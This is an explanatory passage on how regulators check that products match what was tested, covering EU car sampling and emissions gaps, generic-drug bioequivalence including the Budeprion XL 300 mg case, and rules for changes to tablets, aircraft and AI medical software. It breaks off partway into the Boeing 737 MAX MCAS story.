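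Inspectors may base their minimum number of samples on the results of the manufacturer's own checks. This saves effort when the manufacturer reports honestly, but a manufacturer that falsified its results could reduce the number of cars that outsiders test. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022) amended several annexes, including the one containing this rule, partly to deal with software updates.

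### How a sequential sampling plan reaches a decision

For exhaust emissions, the EU uses a statistical method from UN Regulation No. 154, a set of vehicle test rules from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). According to UNECE's flowchart, testers measure three cars and calculate a test statistic. They first check whether the family of cars fails on any pollutant or other regulated value, such as CO2, and then whether it passes. Once the family passes on a pollutant, they stop evaluating that pollutant.

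This is *sequential sampling*, in which the number of units tested depends on the results so far. The simplified plan below shows how it works, with invented limits rather than those of the UN method.

Suppose the legal limit for nitrogen oxides is 60 milligrams per kilometre, and emissions from cars in the same family have a standard deviation of 6 milligrams per kilometre. Testers keep a running total, adding the amount by which each car exceeds the limit or subtracting the amount by which it falls below. They test at least three cars and at most six. From the third car on, the family passes if the total is −18 or lower and fails if it is +18 or higher. If neither has happened after six cars, the family passes if the total is zero or lower and fails otherwise.

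| Car | Measured (mg/km) | Difference from limit | Running total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | +6 | +6 | Too early |
| 2 | 55 | −5 | +1 | Too early |
| 3 | 58 | −2 | −1 | Test another |
| 4 | 52 | −8 | −9 | Test another |
| 5 | 50 | −10 | −19 | Pass |

The family passes with an average of 56.2 milligrams, even though the first car was over the limit.

If the values are normally distributed, a family that averages 63 milligrams, 5 percent over the limit, still passes about 11 percent of the time, a risk to buyers and to anyone who breathes the exhaust. At an average of 66 milligrams, the chance of passing drops below 1 percent. The maker has an equal risk, because a family that averages 57 milligrams fails about 11 percent of the time.

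A maker can reduce its risk by designing cars to stay well below the limit. A family that averages 48 milligrams passes after only three cars about 96 percent of the time. Sequential plans therefore require few tests for clean families, and most of the testing goes to families whose compliance is in doubt.

The plan tests the family's average, so it offers little protection to the buyer of a particular car. In the family that averages 57 milligrams, about 31 percent of cars exceed the limit, yet the family passes nearly nine times out of ten. That may be acceptable for air pollution, since the harm depends mainly on the total from all cars. It would be a poor way to test brakes, because good brakes on one car don't make up for bad brakes on another.

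### Tests on cars already sold

Until September 2020, European authorities mainly tested prototypes before approval, according to the carmakers' association VDA. The current regulation also requires *market surveillance*, in which authorities check vehicles already on sale. A country may put its approval and market surveillance authorities in the same organisation, but it must manage them separately, because officials could otherwise end up investigating their own approvals.

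Each country must carry out at least one test a year for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered there in the previous year, and never fewer than five. If a country carries out more than five, at least a fifth of the minimum number must be emissions tests. VDA reports that Germany planned 70 inspections a year in the medium term and 200 in the long term. Seventy tests would meet the minimum for 2.8 million new vehicles, and at least 14 of them would have to cover emissions.

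Based on VDA's figures of about 13 million cars and 2 million commercial vehicles a year across the EU, the minimum is roughly 375 tests. If one vehicle in 1,000 had a production defect, 375 random tests would have only about a 31 percent chance of including a defective one, so they are better suited to finding design faults. Authorities must also take account of risk, substantiated complaints and test results from recognised outside groups when planning checks, which improves the chance of finding a defective vehicle.

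The European Commission runs its own tests. It selects production vehicles, which the manufacturer must supply in return for fair compensation, or borrows registered cars with their owners' agreement. Borrowed cars are harder for the manufacturer to prepare for a test. If the Commission hires a technical service, it may not choose the one that did the original approval test, so that no laboratory checks its own work.

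*In-service conformity* checks test whether cars in use still meet pollution limits. Euro 7 will apply to new types from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars a year later, with more time for small manufacturers. Under its rules, testers use properly maintained cars that are at least six months old and have covered at least 15,000 kilometres. Cars are no longer eligible once they reach ten years or 200,000 kilometres, whichever comes first. Both the maker and the approving authority must carry out checks, except that checks are optional for vehicle families with fewer than 5,000 EU sales a year. Other authorities, the Commission and recognised outside groups may also test.

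According to the recitals of an earlier European Union regulation, these checks covered only pollutants measured in the main laboratory test before the EU added road tests.

The authority that approved the type decides whether a family has failed and approves the maker's plan to correct the problem. It may be reluctant to find fault with a type it approved. Other authorities can challenge its decision through a formal dispute procedure, so it can't simply ignore a bad result from abroad.

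### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a car meets the federal safety standards and attaches a label saying so. No authority approves the car's safety before it goes on sale, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some new cars, tests them and can order a recall if they fail.

For exhaust pollutants, US law requires the manufacturer to obtain a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency before sale, normally for each model year. In Europe, the same term means the manufacturer's own declaration about a single car.

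American safety regulators test the cars that customers would receive, so they don't have to ask whether a prototype was representative. But thousands of people may already own an unsafe model by the time regulators test it, if they test it at all. European approval can stop a bad design before anyone buys it, but it relies on evidence from cars supplied by the maker. The EU has had some of the benefits of both approaches since it added market surveillance to its approval system, although 375 tests a year is a modest addition.

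A country can also adopt an approval test without its production checks. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 111/00* (2024) reproduces UN Regulation No. 154 but does not require compliance with the regulation's section on conformity of production or its statistical method. Passing the test under that rule alone would give no assurance that cars built later match the one tested.

### Why conforming cars use more fuel than their official figures

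Production cars can match the approved car exactly and still burn far more fuel on the road than their certified figures. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has tracked this gap for years by comparing official CO2 figures with on-road emissions, which depend directly on the amount of fuel burned.

For cars first registered in 2001, road emissions were about 4 percent above the official figure. By 2016 the excess had reached about 37 percent, according to *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026). In 2017 the EU began to replace its old laboratory test with a more realistic one, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), and for cars registered in 2018 the gap under the new test was only about 8 percent. Factories did not become that much more consistent in two years, so most of the earlier gap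 must have come from the test and the way makers used it.

The gap has since begun to widen again, but estimates of its size vary with the data. ICCT (2024) found a gap of 14.1 percent for 2022, using fuel records that drivers had entered on a German website. Díaz and colleagues found only 11 to 12 percent for 2021 to 2023 using the same website. Their main source is the fuel meters that the EU has required in new cars since 2021, which show a gap of 18 percent for cars registered in 2021 and 19 percent for those registered in 2023. These data cover about 8 million cars, including plug-in hybrids, and do not depend on drivers keeping records. But workshops collect much of the data during servicing, so the sample isn't random, and a rise of one percentage point is weak evidence of a trend.

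The gap is very large for plug-in hybrids, which have both a combustion engine and a battery that owners can charge from the mains. These cars made up 9 percent of new registrations in Europe in 2025, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026).

| Plug-in hybrids | Official CO2 (g/km) | CO2 on the road (g/km) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered in 2021 | 37 | 130 | 3.5 |
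| Registered in 2023 | 29 | 134 | 4.6 |
| EU data for 2024 | 24 | 145 | 6.0 |

The figures for 2021 and 2023 come from an ICCT study of about 920,000 cars, as reported in Techno-Science's *Plug-in hybrids*. Díaz and colleagues put the 2023 ratio slightly higher, at about 5. The 2024 figures come from 220,000 cars, according to 4troxoi's *Επίσημο*, a Greek report on the EU data. The report gives 169 grams for cars with only a combustion engine, so plug-in hybrids emitted just 14 percent less on the road.

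The official emissions figure for a plug-in hybrid depends on the *utility factor*, the share of its distance that regulators assume it will cover mainly on battery power. Techno-Science reports that type approval assumed about 80 percent for the cars in the ICCT study and that the actual share was close to 20 percent. Suppose a car emits nothing on its battery and 140 grams per kilometre on its engine. With a utility factor of 80 percent, its official figure is 0.2 × 140, or 28 grams per kilometre. If its owner rarely plugs it in and drives only 20 percent of the distance on the battery, it emits 0.8 × 140, or 112 grams per kilometre, four times the official figure.

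Production checks would find nothing wrong with this car. If inspectors took it from its owner and repeated the official test, they would get 28 grams again. The car matches its approved type, which passed the test, but the official figure is based on a wrong assumption about drivers. In-service conformity checks would also miss the problem because they exclude CO2. Authorities verify the CO2 figures of used cars through a separate procedure, but it compares them with the official values, not with emissions in everyday driving.

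No test could give one emissions figure that is right for every driver. *Towards zero CO2 emissions*, a study by the European Commission's research centre, analysed data from 7.7 million cars and found that emissions on the road varied with technical, behavioural and geographical factors. An official figure can therefore reasonably be wrong for an individual driver, but it should not be wrong by a factor of six for the average driver.

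The error also weakens climate policy, since the EU sets carmakers' CO2 targets in terms of official values. Díaz and colleagues estimate that average official CO2 emissions from new cars fell by 28 percent between 2018 and 2023, while emissions on the road fell by only 15 percent. Excluding zero-emission cars, official emissions fell by 16 percent and on-road emissions by 1 percent.

The EU made a first correction to the plug-in hybrid calculation in 2025 and plans a second for 2027. Carmakers want it to scrap the second, according to *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* (Popa, 2026). The campaign group T&E, which published *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, wants the EU to keep it. A lower utility factor would raise the official figures without changing any car. In the example above, cutting the factor from 80 to 50 percent would raise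 the official figure from 28 to 70 grams, still well below the 112 grams the car emits on the road.

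## Proving that a different version of a medicine is equivalent

A generic tablet contains the same amount of the same active ingredient as the brand-name tablet, but another company makes it, often with different fillers and coatings. It does not match the brand's documented design, so a conformity inspection could not link it to the brand's clinical trials. The maker must instead show *bioequivalence*, meaning that the two medicines deliver the active ingredient into the blood at rates and in amounts that differ by no more than a set margin. A company that changes its own medicine after the trials may also have to show that the new version is bioequivalent to the one tested.

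### Why regulators compare blood levels

Generic makers do not repeat the brand's clinical trials, because those trials have already shown what the drug does once it reaches the bloodstream. *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs* (Davit, Nwakama and colleagues, 2009), a review by FDA staff, states the underlying assumption that two products will have the same effect if they deliver the active ingredient into the blood at the same rate and to the same extent.

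A new clinical trial would also be a poor way to find a difference between two tablets. If an antidepressant helps half the people who take it, a company would need about 2,500 patients to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the generic's success rate is at most 5 percentage points lower. Many of those patients might do equally well on slightly less of the drug, so the trial could still miss a fault in the tablet. Blood samples from a few dozen volunteers would reveal the fault more directly. This method only works for medicines that act through the bloodstream, so the maker of a skin cream usually needs other evidence.

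The usual study is a *crossover trial*, in which each volunteer takes both products in random order, with a gap between them. Comparing the two products within the same person removes the effect of the large differences between people in how they absorb a drug. FDA's *M13A Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024) recommends single doses, healthy adults and a gap of at least five half-lives, by which time only about 3 percent of the first dose remains in the body.

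Analysts then compare two quantities:

- **Peak concentration** (Cmax) is the highest level of the drug measured in the blood. It depends partly on how fast the body absorbs the drug.
- **Total exposure** (AUC) is the area under the curve of concentration against time. It reflects how much of the drug the body absorbs.

A drug that stays at 50 nanograms per millilitre for ten hours gives the same total exposure as one that stays at 100 for five hours, but its peak is half as high. A generic therefore has to match the brand on both total exposure and peak concentration.

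Volunteers usually fast before taking the tablets, because an empty stomach makes differences between products easier to see. When a product has a complex formulation or manufacturing process, food might affect the two versions differently, so the FDA also wants a trial after a fatty meal of about 900 to 1,000 calories. According to Davit and colleagues, one generic version of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system, was equivalent to the brand when volunteers took it in water but not when they took it in apple juice.

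### The 80 to 125 percent rule

Analysts divide the generic's average drug level by the brand's. They use geometric means because drug levels tend to vary by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. If one volunteer absorbs twice as much from the generic as from the brand and another absorbs half as much, the ordinary average of the two ratios is 1.25, but the geometric mean is 1.

A trial can only estimate this ratio, so analysts calculate a 90 percent confidence interval, a range that would contain the true ratio in 90 percent of such trials. For most drugs, the whole interval must lie between 80.00 and 125.00 percent for both peak concentration and total exposure. FDA medical experts judged that a 20 percent difference in blood levels would not matter clinically for most drugs. The upper limit is 125 percent because a brand that delivers 20 percent less than the generic gives a ratio of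 1 ÷ 0.8, or 125 percent.

In a standard crossover trial, the ends of the interval are

R × exp(±t × s × √(2/n))

where R is the measured ratio, n is the number of volunteers and t is a statistical multiplier, 1.717 for 24 volunteers. The remaining term, s, comes from the *within-person variation*, which is how much one person's result changes from one dose to the next of the same product. If that variation is v, s equals √ln(1 + v²).

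Suppose a generic's true ratio is 0.95, and a trial with 24 volunteers happens to measure exactly that.

| Within-person variation | s | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.198 | 86.1% to 104.8% | Pass |
| 40% | 0.385 | 78.5% to 115.0% | Fail |

The two products differ by the same amount in both rows. The more variable drug fails because the trial was too imprecise to rule out a ratio below 80 percent. In practice the measured ratio would also vary by chance, so the generic would pass about nine times in ten with the less variable drug and only about one time in five with the more variable one.

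The remedy is a larger trial. EMA's *ICH M13A Guideline on bioequivalence for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms* (2024) calls for companies to plan for at least an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence. For the variable drug, that would take about 66 volunteers. Any crossover trial needs usable data from at least 12 people.

When a drug's level in the same patient varies a lot from dose to dose, the FDA also lets companies widen the limits in line with the brand-name drug's variability, as long as the measured ratio stays within a separate limit. Davit and colleagues defend this by arguing that such drugs have proved safe and effective despite that variation.

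### Failing to find a difference

In the early years of its generic drug programme, the FDA used an ordinary significance test for a difference between the two averages. The test gave perverse results. Suppose 12 volunteers take a drug with 40 percent within-person variation, and the generic delivers only 75 percent as much as the brand. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the generic would have passed. Under the present rule it fails badly, with an interval of 56 to 100 percent.

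The old test could also reject a good product. If 60 volunteers take a drug with 10 percent variation and the measured ratio is 96 percent, the difference is statistically significant. But the confidence interval runs from 93 to 99 percent, so any real difference is too small to matter. A company could therefore improve its chances under the old test by running a small, imprecise trial. Now the company has to prove that the difference is small, which is harder with an imprecise trial.

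The limits of 80 and 125 percent apply to the whole confidence interval, not just to the measured ratio. The rule is therefore stricter than the common misreading that a generic may differ from the brand by anything from −20 to +25 percent. In a study with 24 volunteers, the measured ratio has to fall between about 88 and 113 percent if the variation is 20 percent, and between 97 and 103 percent if it is 40 percent. A generic whose true ratio was exactly 80 or 125 percent would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing.

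Approved generics are usually much closer to the brand than the limits require. Davit and colleagues examined 2,070 trials of generics that the FDA approved from 1996 to 2007. On average, generic and brand differed by 4.35 percent in peak concentration and 3.56 percent in total exposure, and total exposure differed by less than 10 percent in nearly 98 percent of the trials.

These figures are somewhat flattering because they include only trials that passed, and companies did not have to submit failed trials at the time. A company whose generic was exactly at a limit could have had up to a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten separate trials. Since July 2009 the FDA has required companies to submit every bioequivalence trial of the formulation they want to sell.

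The present guideline closes off other ways of choosing favourable data. Companies must document which volunteers they are excluding before the laboratory analyses the blood, and they may not drop an extreme result merely because it is extreme. (None of this helps if a company or its contractor falsifies the data.)

### From the trial formulation to the marketed tablet

Brand-name companies use the same method when the product they want to sell differs from the one in their clinical trials. A company might run its main trial with a capsule and later decide to sell a tablet. A *bridging study* is a smaller study that tests whether the earlier results apply to the changed product. In this case, it would compare blood levels from the tablet and the capsule.

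Several such steps can separate a medicine from its original trials. FDA first approved the antidepressant bupropion, sold as Wellbutrin, in 1985 as a tablet taken three times a day. FDA's *Review of Therapeutic Equivalence* explains that the agency approved a twice-daily version in 1996 and a once-daily version, Wellbutrin XL, in 2003 because they produced similar blood levels, without requiring new trials of their effectiveness. Generic makers then compared their tablets with Wellbutrin XL. Differences that look harmless at each step could add up. If each of three successive versions delivered 5 percent less of the drug than the one before, the last would deliver 14 percent less than the original.

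The tablets in a bioequivalence trial must also represent the ones the factory will sell. The FDA's guideline says they should usually come from a batch of at least 100,000 units or a tenth of production scale, whichever is greater. A factory that will make 2 million tablets at a time therefore needs a test batch of at least 200,000, one that will make 500,000 needs at least 100,000, and one that will make only 80,000 needs a full production batch. The FDA's *Immediate Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (1995) used the same minimum to define a pilot-scale batch. Batch size matters because powder may mix differently in a small laboratory blender, and a slower press may make harder tablets that dissolve more slowly.

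The trial normally uses one batch of each product, so the confidence interval reflects variation among doses and people, but not among batches. If a factory's batches differ by 5 percent in how much drug they deliver, the result could be off by 5 percent no matter how many volunteers take part. Measuring the drug content of both batches helps, and the FDA wants them to agree within 5 percent, but batches with the same content can still dissolve at different speeds.

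### Dissolution tests and untested strengths

Companies often sell a medicine in several strengths and test only one of them in people. For the others, they can sometimes rely on a *dissolution test*, in which technicians stir a tablet in warm fluid and measure how much of the drug has dissolved at set times.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators around the world, sets out when this is enough in *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2026). The strengths should normally contain the same ingredients in the same proportions, and the factory should make them in the same way. Technicians then test at least 12 units of each strength at three levels of acidity, which roughly cover the range from the stomach to the intestine, and by the factory's quality-control method.

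If at least 85 percent of the drug dissolves within 15 minutes from both strengths, the company can treat them as similar without further calculation. Otherwise it normally calculates a similarity score called *f2*:

f2 = 50 × log₁₀(100 ÷ √(1 + D))

D is the average of the squared differences between the two strengths, in percentage points, over the chosen times. Identical results score 100, and a difference of 10 points at every time scores almost exactly 50, the pass mark.

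| Time | Tested strength dissolved | Other strength dissolved | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40% | 34% | 6 | 36 |
| 20 minutes | 65% | 57% | 8 | 64 |
| 30 minutes | 87% | 83% | 4 | 16 |

Here D is 116 ÷ 3, or 38.7, and f2 is about 60, so the strengths count as similar. Because f2 averages over time, it can be high despite a large difference at one point. Differences of 16, 4 and 2 points would still give an f2 of about 51. Extra measurements after most of the drug has dissolved would also raise f2, because the differences there are small. ICH therefore allows no more than six time points in the calculation, and normally only one from the flat end of the curve. When results vary widely between tablets, the company must also show that the uncertainty in f2 is acceptably small.

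A good score means only that two strengths of one company's product dissolve alike in a glass vessel. The company still needs to choose the right strength for the trial in people, which is normally the highest. If the body absorbs a smaller share of larger doses because absorption becomes saturated, the lowest strength is the more sensitive choice. If the cause is the drug's poor solubility, the company should test both the highest and the lowest.

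ICH adopted these rules for untested strengths, known as M13B, on 4 August 2026. Its main guideline on bioequivalence trials, M13A, dates from July 2024, and the FDA issued it as US guidance that October. A third part, M13C, will cover highly variable drugs and drugs with a narrow safe range, and an FDA timetable put its public draft at about June 2027. The series covers immediate-release tablets and capsules. It would not have applied to the best-known failure of reasoning from one strength to another, because that case involved an extended-release tablet.

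### Budeprion XL 300 mg

In December 2006 the FDA approved Budeprion XL 300 mg, a generic version of Wellbutrin XL made by Impax Laboratories and sold by Teva. Nobody had compared the 300 mg tablets with the brand in people. Bupropion can cause seizures at high doses, so Impax had tested the 150 mg tablets, and the FDA assumed, as its guidance then allowed, that the result would also hold for 300 mg.

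The 150 mg trials had compared Budeprion with the brand as follows, with 90 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Volunteers | Peak concentration | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Fasting | 89% (80.3% to 98.2%) | 98% (91.9% to 104.4%) |
| After a meal | 110% (103.2% to 118.0%) | 108% (101.4% to 115.4%) |

Every interval fell within the limits, but the one for the fasting peak did so by only 0.3 percentage points. Budeprion also reached its peak after two to three hours, compared with five to six for Wellbutrin XL. The FDA had no limit for this difference, but looked at it and did not consider it clinically significant.

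Complaints began soon after the approval. In the first half of 2007 the FDA received 85 reports from people who had switched to Budeprion 300 mg, 78 of which described a loss of antidepressant effect. More than half of the patients who switched back reported an improvement. That year ConsumerLab, a private testing company, found that Budeprion released 34 percent of its drug in two hours, compared with 8 percent for the brand-name version, according to *US says Teva antidepressant is ineffective* (Perrone, 2012).

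In April 2008 the FDA defended the product, pointing out that depression returns within a month in about 5 to 8 percent of patients who keep taking an effective drug. If 10,000 people switched, 500 to 800 would get worse even if the tablets were identical, and hundreds of thousands had switched. The agency was right that 78 reports could not prove a fault, but they could not rule one out either, because so few people report a relapse that thousands of extra cases could have gone unnoticed. The FDA nevertheless concluded that blaming the generic would be "incorrect". It had in effect treated a failure to prove a difference as evidence of equivalence, a mistake that its own statistical rule prevents in trials.

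The complaints continued, and the FDA asked Impax and Teva to test the 300 mg tablets directly, including in patients who had reported problems. The companies began a trial but ended it in late 2011, saying they could not recruit enough of those patients. In 2010, the FDA had decided to sponsor its own trial in 24 healthy volunteers, and the results arrived in August 2012. According to FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies* update on bupropion (2013), Budeprion 300 mg did not release the drug into the blood at the same rate or to the same extent as the brand. The announcement gave no ratios, so readers could not tell how far the product had missed the limits.

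Teva stopped shipping the tablets in September 2012, and the FDA formally withdrew their approval in March 2013, as RAPS's *FDA Withdraws Approval for Impax's Budeprion after Bioequivalence Concerns Raised* (2013) reported. The 150 mg tablets stayed on sale. The trial does not prove that the generic caused the relapses described in the complaints, and many of those relapses would have happened anyway. The FDA said only that the drug might not work as well as it should in some patients.

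The agency had approved four other 300 mg generics by the same reasoning and now asked their makers to test them directly. Three passed, but Watson's did not, and the company agreed to withdraw it. The headline of Pink Sheet's *Watson's Bupropion XL Undone By Outlier Patient, Bankrupt CRO* (2013) attributes this to one unusual patient and the research contractor's bankruptcy, so the case against Watson's tablet may be weaker than the case against Budeprion. Even so, the FDA had rated five products as equivalent on that assumption, and it withdrew the rating from two once it had direct evidence.

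It is not clear why the 150 mg result did not hold at the higher strength. One suggestion was that the larger dose overwhelmed the enzymes that break the drug down in the gut. FDA research tested this by giving volunteers two strengths each of immediate-, sustained- and extended-release bupropion. It found no differences in the ratio of breakdown products to the drug, which counts against the idea.

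Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, later acknowledged that its conservative approach "did not provide the right conclusion" in time, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Generics Research Forges Ahead After Agency's Bupropion Mea Culpa*. Caution about seizures had kept the 300 mg bupropion tablets out of trials, even though doctors were already prescribing them. Eventually, 24 healthy volunteers took them in the FDA's own trial. The agency no longer accepts 150 mg results as evidence for the 300 mg tablets.

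Inferences from one strength to another can still be sound. Zhang (2024), in *Case Studies of In vivo Pharmacokinetic Bioequivalence Study to Support SUPAC Changes*, describes extended-release capsules from 10 to 100 mg that differ only in how many identical beads they contain. After a major manufacturing change, the FDA asked for a trial of only the 100 mg capsule, because the change should affect every bead in the same way. For extended-release tablets whose proportions of ingredients differed between strengths, it asked for trials of two strengths.

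### Patients who differ from the average

Because the rule compares averages, it can miss differences that cancel out. Suppose half the volunteers absorb 25 percent more from a generic than from the brand and the other half absorb 20 percent less, so the geometric mean ratio is 1. With 24 volunteers and 20 percent within-person variation, the interval would run from about 88 to 113 percent. The generic would pass even though everyone's absorption differed by as much as the limits allow. To detect this, a trial would have to give each person each product more than once, so that analysts could distinguish a consistent individual response from ordinary variation.

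The FDA replies that drug levels already vary a lot in patients who keep taking the same product, and that switching to a generic adds very little variation. Evidence from patients mostly supports this. Davit and colleagues cite a study of 49,673 people taking metoprolol, a heart drug, which found no difference in serious cardiovascular events between brand and generic users after adjustment for other factors. They also cite a review of 47 studies of heart drugs that found similar results for brands and generics on nearly all clinical outcomes. But these studies also compare groups, so they provide little information about a rare patient who reacts badly to one version. The abandoned Budeprion trial would have studied such patients.

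The concern is most serious for drugs with a *narrow therapeutic range*, where the gap between too little and too much is small. In an Israeli study, 975 patients switched from Coumadin, a brand of the blood thinner warfarin, to a generic, and some then needed higher doses. Two other studies of generic warfarin found no significant change in how well patients' blood clotted.

Regulators apply tighter rules to drugs with a narrow therapeutic range. European authorities usually narrow the limits to 90.00 to 111.11 percent. The generic in the earlier example, with a ratio of 0.95 and 20 percent within-person variation, would then fail with 24 volunteers. If the variation were 10 percent, its interval would be about 90.4 to 99.8 percent and it would barely pass. The FDA also requires new blood-level trials after smaller ingredient changes to these drugs than to others.

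Stricter testing has raised doubts about at least one approved generic. The FDA strengthened its testing recommendations for tacrolimus, which prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, after it had approved several generics. Studies then found that Accord's version might deliver higher concentrations than the brand-name drug, and the agency downgraded the generic's rating, Pink Sheet reported. The agency found no problem with five other generics.

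A further objection is that two generics can each be equivalent to the brand but not to each other. Suppose one delivers 90 percent as much drug as the brand and the other 112 percent. With 24 volunteers and 20 percent variation, both would pass, with confidence intervals of about 82 to 99 percent and 102 to 124 percent. But the second delivers 24 percent more than the first, and a trial comparing them directly would fail. Regulators do not normally require that trial, and a pharmacy may change suppliers without the doctor knowing.

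Such pairs are possible but seem to be rare. *Investigation into the interchangeability of generic formulations using immunosuppressants* covered 120 bioequivalence trials of nine drugs, including immunosuppressants and other medicines. The generics differed from the brand by an average of 4.5 percent in total exposure and 5.1 percent in peak concentration. In the 2,070 trials of the larger FDA review, the generic-to-brand ratios had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points for exposure and 6 for peak concentration. As a rough estimate, if the ratios of two generics are independent and normally distributed, fewer than one pair in 100 would fall outside the 80 to 125 percent range for peak concentration, and almost none would for exposure.

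That estimate covers only the strengths that companies tested. Budeprion's 150 mg trials should be among the 2,070, since the FDA approved the drug in 2006, but the review could not show that the 300 mg tablets were different. For transplant drugs, where a small change in dose can matter most, the American Society of Transplantation has recommended teaching patients to tell their doctors about any switch to a generic or between generics.

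## Deciding how much retesting a change requires

A company with an approved tablet will probably want to change it, perhaps because a supplier has closed or a faster press has become available. If the company had to repeat every test after every change, it would put off even useful changes. Regulators therefore sort changes by how likely they are to alter the original test results, and ask for more evidence when the risk is higher. This sorting is a prediction made before anyone has tested the changed product, so it can be wrong.

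### Three levels of change to a tablet

The FDA's 1995 guidance on ordinary tablets and capsules, known as SUPAC (scale-up and post-approval changes), divides changes into up to three levels. For inactive ingredients, a Level 1 change is unlikely to have any detectable effect on the product, a Level 2 change could have a significant effect, and a Level 3 change is likely to. Similar levels apply to changes in the factory site, batch size and manufacturing process.

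| Level | Example | Main evidence | How the company reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removing a colouring | Routine release tests and a long-term stability study of one batch | In its annual report |
| 2 | Switching to another grade of the same filler | Also dissolution tests and three months of stability data under harsher storage conditions | In an application that the FDA must approve first |
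| 3 | Pressing tablets from dry powder instead of wetting it into granules first | Also a bioequivalence trial in people, unless laboratory tests reliably predict blood levels | In an application that the FDA must approve first |

A third reporting route, the "changes being effected" supplement, lies between these two. The company notifies the FDA and can sell the changed tablets without waiting for approval, although some changes require 30 days' notice. The FDA may later decline to approve the change, and by then patients may already have taken the tablets.

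A higher-level change can sometimes take a less demanding route than a lower-level one. Moving production to another city is a Level 3 site change, but if the equipment, procedures and controls stay the same, the company needs only dissolution and stability data and can use the middle route. Changing the grade of filler is a Level 2 change but requires prior approval. The FDA presumably thinks the formulation matters more than the location. But the staff at the new factory may never have made the product before, and dissolution tests on a few early batches are weak evidence of how consistently they will make it.

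The evidence for a Level 2 ingredient change also depends on the drug. If the drug dissolves easily and the gut absorbs it well, the company only needs to show that 85 percent of it dissolves in acid within 15 minutes. If the gut absorbs it well but it dissolves poorly, the company must compare the old and new tablets in five different fluids. A drug counts as poorly soluble if its largest dose needs more than 250 millilitres of fluid to dissolve, roughly a glass of water. Any ingredient change beyond the Level 1 limits needs a trial in people if the drug both dissolves and absorbs poorly, or if it has a narrow therapeutic range, as warfarin does.

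FDA's *SUPAC-MR* (1997) covers the same kinds of change for tablets that release their drug slowly or after a delay.

Fixed percentages work less well for biological products such as vaccines and antibodies, because laboratory tests cannot fully characterize them. Under the international guideline ICH Q5E, the maker should instead show that the product is *comparable* before and after a manufacturing change. This means that the two versions are highly similar, though not necessarily identical, and that the maker knows enough about any differences to conclude that they will not harm safety or effectiveness.

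Suppose a company moves production of an antibody to a larger tank and finds that the sugar molecules attached to it have changed slightly. If earlier research showed that these sugars have no effect in the body, laboratory comparisons may be enough. If the sugars affect how long the antibody stays in the blood, the company will probably need a study in people. This approach is more flexible than SUPAC but depends more on how well the company understands its product.

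### Changes to aircraft and cars

Under the US aviation rules in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a design change is *minor* if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is *major*. A company can get a minor change approved by a method acceptable to the FAA before sending the agency any data. For a major change, it must supply the data and show that the change and every area it affects comply with the rules.

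A change may also have to meet stricter safety standards than the original aircraft did, because standards may have become stricter since that aircraft was approved. Under section 21.101, the changed areas, and any others the change affects, must normally meet the standards in force when the company applies for the change. The company may use older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not *significant*, or that meeting a newer standard would be impractical or would add little safety. Areas that the change does not affect can also keep their old standards.

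A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) gives the example of pressurising an unpressurised fuselage. If a change is so extensive that most of the earlier evidence no longer applies, the company needs a new type certificate.

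The affected area can be much larger than the changed part. Adding a fuel tank, for instance, can alter how fuel moves between the existing tanks, so the whole fuel system may need a new assessment. Lengthening the fuselage to carry more passengers can affect how quickly they get out in an emergency, even if the seats and exits stay the same.

For cars, an EU authority issues a *revision* of the approval when a change needs no new tests. It issues an *extension* when the change needs further inspections or tests, when details on the certificate change, or when new requirements have come into force.

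### Agreeing AI updates in advance

The maker of an AI-enabled medical device may want to retrain its software often, which would be slow if every update needed a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a maker can have future updates reviewed along with the device. The plan has three parts: the changes the maker intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, test and release them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications will still need a new application.

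A plan must specify the changes the maker intends to make to the software. Baumhardt (2025) reports in *Small Change* that the December 2024 version of the guidance called for plans to cover a limited number of specific changes. According to the FDA, that version also called for the maker to explain how it would manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release updates. A 2024 draft covering all devices required the maker to define acceptance criteria beforehand, according to JD Supra.

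Suppose a company sells software that finds 92 percent of the lung nodules in a set of scans. The company's plan allows it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, as long as each version's detection rate is no more than 2 percentage points below the previous version's. If four updates in a row each lose 1.5 points, all four pass, but the software now finds only 86 percent of the nodules. If the plan instead required every version to find at least 90 percent, the second update would fail at 89 percent.

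The company might not notice the individual losses. With 400 nodules in a fresh test set, chance alone would shift the measured rate by more than 1.5 points about one time in four. A fixed minimum based on the version the FDA reviewed is therefore safer than a comparison with the previous update.

### How MCAS outgrew its assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS was originally designed to act only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights do not normally encounter. It could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

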